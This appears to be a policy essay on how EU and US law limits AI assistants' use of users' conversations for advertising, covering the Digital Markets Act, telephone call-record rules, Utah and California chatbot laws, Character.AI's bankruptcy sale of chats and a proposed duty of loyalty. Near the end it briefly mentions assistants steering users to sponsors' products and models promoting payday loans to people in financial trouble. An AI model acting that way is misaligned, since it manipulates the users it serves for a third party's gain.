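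The European Commission concluded in April that the Act was "fit for purpose" and didn't need amending. It promised to consider whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, and whether to update gatekeepers' duties for AI. Many of the companies and groups it consulted wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, and many others wanted new ones, such as a separate category for chatbots and AI models. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, thought it was too early to intervene in a young and competitive market.

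### When one service knows everything

In 2012 Google needed Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube to learn where a person went, whom they wrote to and what they watched. An assistant with memory can learn most of this by itself. Article 5(2) limits combining data between services, so it protects people less as a single service does more. OpenAI can build a detailed profile of the runner from what he has told ChatGPT about his race, his knee, his new salary and his holiday plans, and Article 5(2) wouldn't prevent this even if OpenAI were a gatekeeper.

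The GDPR also applies to profiling within one service, and OpenAI still limits itself to contextual ads in Europe. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that this ban holds even where the GDPR would permit the use, including when the user consents. The ban doesn't clearly apply to ChatGPT, because it covers online platforms and the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

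The Digital Markets Act also offers a possible remedy, as the Meta case illustrates. If the Commission designated ChatGPT and listed OpenAI's ad system as a separate service, OpenAI would need users' consent to move their chats from ChatGPT to the ad system. This would work for advertising, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from using a profile to decide which products to recommend in its answers, because that happens inside one service.

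*Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), which the Commission published in October, is more critical of the law than the April review was. It finds gaps in the EU's rules on online advertising and warns that the growing use of AI could make existing problems worse.

### Lost revenue and too many questions

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the 2025 decision amounted to "a multi-billion-dollar tariff" and forced the company to offer an inferior service. Meta surely earns less from people who refuse. In the invented example from the first section, personalisation brought in $29.4 million. It would bring in about $16 million if 45% of users refused, and about $3 million if 90% did. The firm would also face a smaller risk of a fine, because it had asked users properly.

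But when people are free to refuse, a company loses the money it was earning from those who would rather have refused. That seems a poor reason to take the choice away. The objection would be stronger if the loss threatened free services, but Meta still offers Facebook and Instagram for free with less personalised ads.

A better criticism is that the Act causes consent fatigue. People who see too many requests may click whatever makes them disappear, and each gatekeeper can repeat a refused request once a year. The European Commission accepts that the Act causes some friction, but expects most of it to be temporary and blames part of it on gatekeepers' designs. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because new AI features keep creating new requests. A flat ban like the one in the Fitbit case avoids consent requests, but it also applies to people who would have agreed.

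### Delayed products

Google brought AI Overviews to the EU in March 2025, about ten months after their American launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Apple's new Siri still hadn't reached EU iPhones on 1 July 2026. These delays disadvantage Europeans, who wait for tools that others already have.

Apple's complaints about the Digital Markets Act have mostly concerned duties to open its devices to competitors, with little about Article 5(2), the rule on combining personal data. Apple told the Commission that none of its data flows required new consent under that article. Someone who thinks the duties to open devices go too far could still support the rule on combining data.

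### Sharing search data with rivals

Article 6(11) of the same Act seems to have the opposite effect, since it requires Google to give competing search engines data about what people search for, see and click. Google must first anonymise any personal data it shares. Google had offered a dataset under licence, but the staff document found no meaningful uptake, partly because rivals wanted broader data that was still useful after anonymisation. On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must share the data. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2026.

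Google needs a user's consent to pass their searches to another Google service, but has to pass an anonymised version to its competitors. The two rules are consistent if the anonymisation works, since rivals should then learn what people in general search for and nothing about the individual user. But searches are hard to anonymise. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

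In a May 2026 letter to the Commission, the EDPB's chair noted that the duty to anonymise protects only the person who searches (Talus, 2026). If a man looks up his neighbour's name and the word "bankruptcy", removing every trace of him leaves the neighbour in the data. The GDPR still protects her, and both Google and the company that receives the data must comply with it. Talus also warned that the proposed measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, and asked the Commission to monitor closely how they worked in practice.

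Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the sharing duties to include chatbot histories, which would be far harder to anonymise than searches. Removing the runner's name from his conversations would leave details of his race, injury, new employer and salary, which together could easily identify him.

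## American limits on using service data for marketing

The United States has no general rule like the one in the Digital Markets Act against combining data. But since 1996 it has limited how telephone companies may use what they learn from carrying people's calls. The companies challenged the limits as violations of their freedom of speech, winning in 1999 and losing in 2009. An AI firm could make the same argument against a law on assistants and advertising.

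### Call records

When a marathon runner calls a knee clinic, his phone company records whom he called, when, and for how long. It needs this record to bill him, but it could also use it to infer that he has a bad knee and show him ads for knee braces.

Under section 222 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code as *Privacy of customer information*, a phone company without the customer's approval may use identifiable call records mainly to provide the service that produced them. Exceptions include billing, preventing fraud and helping emergency services. The law applies to every phone company.

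Congress didn't define "approval", so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, had to define it. In 1998 it chose an opt-in rule, so a customer's silence counted as a refusal. A company could still use a customer's records to sell more of a service the customer already had, but it needed express consent to use records of local calls to sell the customer a mobile phone plan.

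### Why the companies won in 1999

The phone company U S West challenged the opt-in rule, and the Tenth Circuit (1999), a federal appeals court, struck it down, with one judge dissenting. The FCC had argued that the rule didn't restrict speech, because the company could still tell its customers whatever it liked. The court answered that speech needs an audience as well as a speaker, so a rule that stops a company from choosing its audience restricts speech. That reasoning could apply to almost any law against personalised advertising.

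American law protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. To restrict it, the government must show that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly serves that interest and is no broader than reasonably necessary. The judges who reviewed the FCC's limits on using call records for marketing wanted evidence of a specific harm, such as embarrassment, harassment or identity theft, and didn't think general discomfort was enough. The FCC had no evidence that companies would pass the records to outsiders, and it had conceded that sharing them "within one integrated firm does not raise significant privacy concerns".

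The FCC also hadn't shown that an opt-out rule would give people too little protection. Its best evidence came from U S West, which had phoned customers to ask for permission. 28% agreed, 33% refused, and 39% hung up or asked not to be called again. But when customers had contacted the company about something else, 72% agreed. The court thought the refusals might show only that people dislike marketing.

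The dissenting judge, Mary Beck Briscoe, found the FCC's choice reasonable, because approval implies knowledge and people may not read a notice. U S West's own figures partly support her view, because under an opt-out rule, a customer who hung up before hearing the question could have counted as agreeing.

### Why they lost in 2009

In 2002 the FCC switched to opt-out, even for sharing records with outside marketing partners. Three years later, EPIC warned that data brokers could get call records by impersonating customers, breaking into online accounts or using dishonest employees. In 2007 the FCC brought back opt-in, but only for sharing with outside marketing partners.

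The cable industry's trade association, supported by phone companies, challenged the new rule, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it. Judge Randolph (2009), in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, noted that the companies had conceded that section 222 was constitutional, which left them few grounds for challenging the rule. He also defined privacy more broadly than the Tenth Circuit had, to include deciding who receives one's information, so he considered sharing records without consent a harm even if the partner never leaks them. He held that the FCC didn't need exhaustive evidence to prefer opt-in, because opt-out restricts companies only slightly less.

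The two courts disagreed about privacy, but they also judged different rules. The 1998 rule limited how a company used its own records, while the 2007 rule covered only disclosure to outside marketers, which customers minded more and which put the records at greater risk. Under these precedents, an American law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it limits sharing between firms than if it limits what one firm does with its own data. That favours firms with integrated assistants, which can profit from conversations without sharing them.

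In 2011, the Supreme Court made it harder to defend laws that restrict the use of data for marketing. Vermont had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of what doctors prescribed to market drugs without the doctors' consent, but had let other people use the same records. The Court struck the law down because it singled out marketing, and suggested that a broader privacy law with a few narrow exceptions would have been easier to defend.

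### The phone rules today

The current rules depend on what the company wants to sell. They appear in *Privacy of Customer Information* (2017) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| Use of a customer's call records | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Marketing more of a service the customer already has | None |
| Marketing other communications services | Opt-out |
| Marketing anything else, such as shoes or a mortgage | Opt-in |

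A company that relies on opt-out must wait at least 30 days after giving notice before using the data, and must repeat the notice every two years. It must also tell customers that refusing won't affect their service, so it can't make the kind of consent-or-pay offer that Meta made in Europe. According to EPIC's *NCTA v. FCC*, Verizon paid $7.4 million, or less than $4 for each customer involved, to settle claims that it hadn't told nearly two million customers how to keep their data out of marketing.

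Section 222 doesn't cover AI assistants, because a company isn't acting as a telecommunications carrier when it provides one. It protects the record of the runner's six-minute call to a knee clinic, but not the much fuller description of his knee that he types into ChatGPT.

### Utah: no ads based on what the user types

Utah's rules for one kind of chatbot go further than the phone rules. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist. It applies only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

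The supplier may advertise in the chat if it labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship. But it may not use a user's messages to decide what to advertise or how to present it. It also may not use them to decide whether to show an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. These limits rule out contextual ads as well as personalised ones, and have no exception for users who consent. The supplier may not sell or share users' messages either.

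The law's advertising limits don't prohibit a chatbot from recommending a particular licensed therapist. If the therapist had paid for the recommendation, the supplier might argue that it didn't have to disclose the payment.

### California: contextual ads for children, but no profiles

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, protects people under 18 who use companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes the state's definition of companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. The definition excludes customer service bots and video game characters, among others. It doesn't mention general assistants, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing that ChatGPT can't meet social needs, since many people confide in it.

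The governor signed the law on 10 September 2026, and its advertising limits take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator may not use personal information from the chat to target ads at a child. It may show clearly labelled, age-appropriate contextual ads based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child has expressed during the session, but it may not use those details to profile the child.

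The law also bans selling children's personal information from the chatbot. The operator may use or share it only as necessary to provide or maintain the service, protect safety and security, or meet legal duties. The law separately allows a few other uses.

### One message under both laws

Suppose a 16-year-old writes that a knee injury has stopped her running, that she feels anxious all the time, and that she wants shoes with more cushioning. The table shows what the operator could do if she sent this to a mental health chatbot in Utah, or to a companion chatbot in California after July 2027.

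| What the operator might do | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Show a labelled ad for cushioned shoes in the same session | No | Yes |
| Show a labelled ad for another company's anxiety app in the same session | No | Probably not |
| Show her the same suitable, labelled ad as every other user | Yes | Yes |
| Show a shoe ad next week because of this message | No | No |
| Record her anxiety in an advertising profile | Could not use it to choose her ads | No |
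| Sell the message to an ad company | No | No |

How California law treats the anxiety app is uncertain because the user asked for shoes, not for help with anxiety. If she had also asked for an app, the operator could say that she had expressed an interest in one. When someone is talking about how they feel, it will often be hard to tell whether they have expressed such an interest.

Utah's ban is stricter during the session, but California's limits restrict more afterwards because they cover nearly every other use of what the user wrote. California's limits may also be easier to defend in court. Utah limits the supplier's own use of messages only for advertising, and it exempts ads for the supplier's own chatbot, so a company could compare this limit with the Vermont law. Utah could reply that what people confide about their mental health deserves more protection than doctors' prescribing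 habits.

### Fines, audits and objections

Utah can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if the violation was negligent and $15,000 if it was intentional. For 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $50 million or $150 million. A firm that expected its violations to be discovered would have to weigh such sums seriously against the added ad revenue.

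California also requires operators with annual revenue of at least $500 million to have an independent auditor check their compliance, including with the advertising limits. For chatbots already available, the audit must be done by January 2029. Auditors get access to internal documents, so they could notice a profile that outside researchers testing the chatbot would miss, but the public sees only a high-level summary of the audit.

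A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it imposed disproportionate costs on startups. The final version is looser in places. The June version would have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final version turns memory off by default but doesn't require operators to delete the conversations.

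### Adults using general assistants

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three proposals in Congress. One of the three, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would, among other things, require a chatbot to tell minors that it isn't human. The tracker, which predates the signing of Adam's Law, lists it as having passed committee. If Congress doesn't pass the Youth AI Privacy Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

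Neither state law much protects an adult like the runner, who uses a general assistant and mostly asks about races, shoes and job letters. Utah's law might apply if a court decided that reasonable people see ChatGPT as a source of therapy, but that seems unlikely for a question about shoes. California's law could help him indirectly, because an operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's advertising limits to everyone. But OpenAI already estimates ages, so it probably won't have to apply those limits to adults.

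California's general privacy law gives adults the right to refuse ads based on their activity across different companies' services. The right doesn't cover ads that a company bases on a person's dealings with that company. OpenAI can therefore use the runner's past chats to choose his ads in ChatGPT without giving him that right, although it offers its own setting to turn this off. Apple's tracking prompt has the same weakness. The Federal Trade Commission could still step in, as campaigners asked it to over Meta AI, but it would have to prove its case against each company.

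There is a reasonable case for leaving adults out, but it mainly supports allowing contextual ads. Adults can judge for themselves whether a free assistant is worth the ads, and Utah's rule would stop even the pool owner from seeing an ad for a pool vacuum. The phone rules suggest a compromise for stored conversations. OpenAI could use the runner's chats to offer him a better ChatGPT plan without asking, but would need his express consent to use them to advertise another company's shoes.

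### When the operator goes bankrupt

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is an example of what can happen to conversations when an operator runs out of money. Former Google researchers founded the company, but PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that it stopped developing its own models and came to rely on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. It was then only an operator, so its users' chats were among its main remaining assets.

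Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). They claimed that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

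American bankruptcy law calls for a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, when a sale of personal data would break the company's privacy policy. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge didn't require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. Users' protection therefore depended partly on a policy the company had written itself, much as it did when Google changed its policy on DoubleClick's records.

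In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract for buyers. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first bid for the platform, offering $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company was one day old when Character.AI selected it, and that the judge insisted on learning who was behind it. The company's backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that this first deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

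Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the accounts, brand, apps and AI models. That is about $1.70 for each American account not registered to a minor. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promises that accounts of users under 18, and their data, won't go to the buyer. It disputes that the deal is a sale to a data buyer, saying the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts.

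This is a fair point, because many users would be upset to lose their conversations. But the company mentions no limit on using adults' chats for advertising, only the buyer's commitment to high standards of safety and privacy. The promise about minors may also not cover some of them. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, notes that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, which gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions.

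Adam's Law might not have prevented such a sale. It bans selling children's chats but doesn't define "sell", and California's general privacy law doesn't usually count a transfer to a new owner in bankruptcy as a sale. The new owner would still have to obey Adam's Law as the operator. *The New Distressed Asset*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, also warns that buying data in a bankruptcy sale may not free the buyer from privacy law.

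In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the judge had an ombudsman's recommendations when he considered whether bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transferring personal data. He approved a sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder.

### A duty of loyalty

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a broader rule under which assistants would owe their users a fiduciary duty like the one lawyers owe their clients. A fiduciary must act in another person's best interests and can't profit at that person's expense without their consent. Erickson argues that a company takes on similar responsibilities when it designs an assistant to seem like an attentive adviser, because people will trust it as one.

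An assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, avoid it or decline to answer. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked for advice on a small-business loan. The company also couldn't sell or exploit what users told it in ways that harmed them.

Such a duty would protect adults and apply even when no data left the service. None of the laws on combining or sharing data would cover the question about headphones that steered a customer towards the sponsor's pair, but this duty could. It would much more easily cover the models that promoted payday loans to people in financial trouble.

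Erickson anticipates the objection that an assistant is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. He replies that a hammer doesn't give advice on every part of someone's life, and that the duty could fall on the companies behind the assistant. Critics might also object that this would be impractical or hold back the technology, and he answers that law firms and medical practices manage it. That answer is only partly convincing, since a doctor sees a limited number of patients and can ask a colleague about a doubtful case, while an assistant may answer millions of people a day.

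A loyal assistant might also become overbearing. If someone asks which vape to buy, acting in their best interests could mean refusing to answer. Erickson would have the assistant answer with a warning and refuse only in extreme cases, but he admits that it will be hard to decide when to refuse.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more serious problem with an earlier proposal of this kind for online platforms. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and if the company earns its money from advertising, those duties will often conflict with its users' interests. A doctor doesn't normally have that conflict with every patient. A court that strictly enforced loyalty to users might have to forbid much of the business, while a lenient one might accept a disclosure and change very little. In the book experiment, disclosure didn't stop most people from choosing a sponsored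 book.

If a company may profit from users' data with their consent, lawmakers still have to decide whether silence counts as consent. Phone companies and the FCC fought over that question for a decade.

With an integrated assistant, it would at least be clear which company owed the duty of loyalty. It would be less clear for the recipe site, whose chatbot runs on another company's model. If the chatbot pushed a sponsor's expensive saucepan, the site could blame the model and the developer could blame the site's instructions. A court would need to see the system prompt and evidence of how the developer had trained the model before deciding which company had been disloyal.
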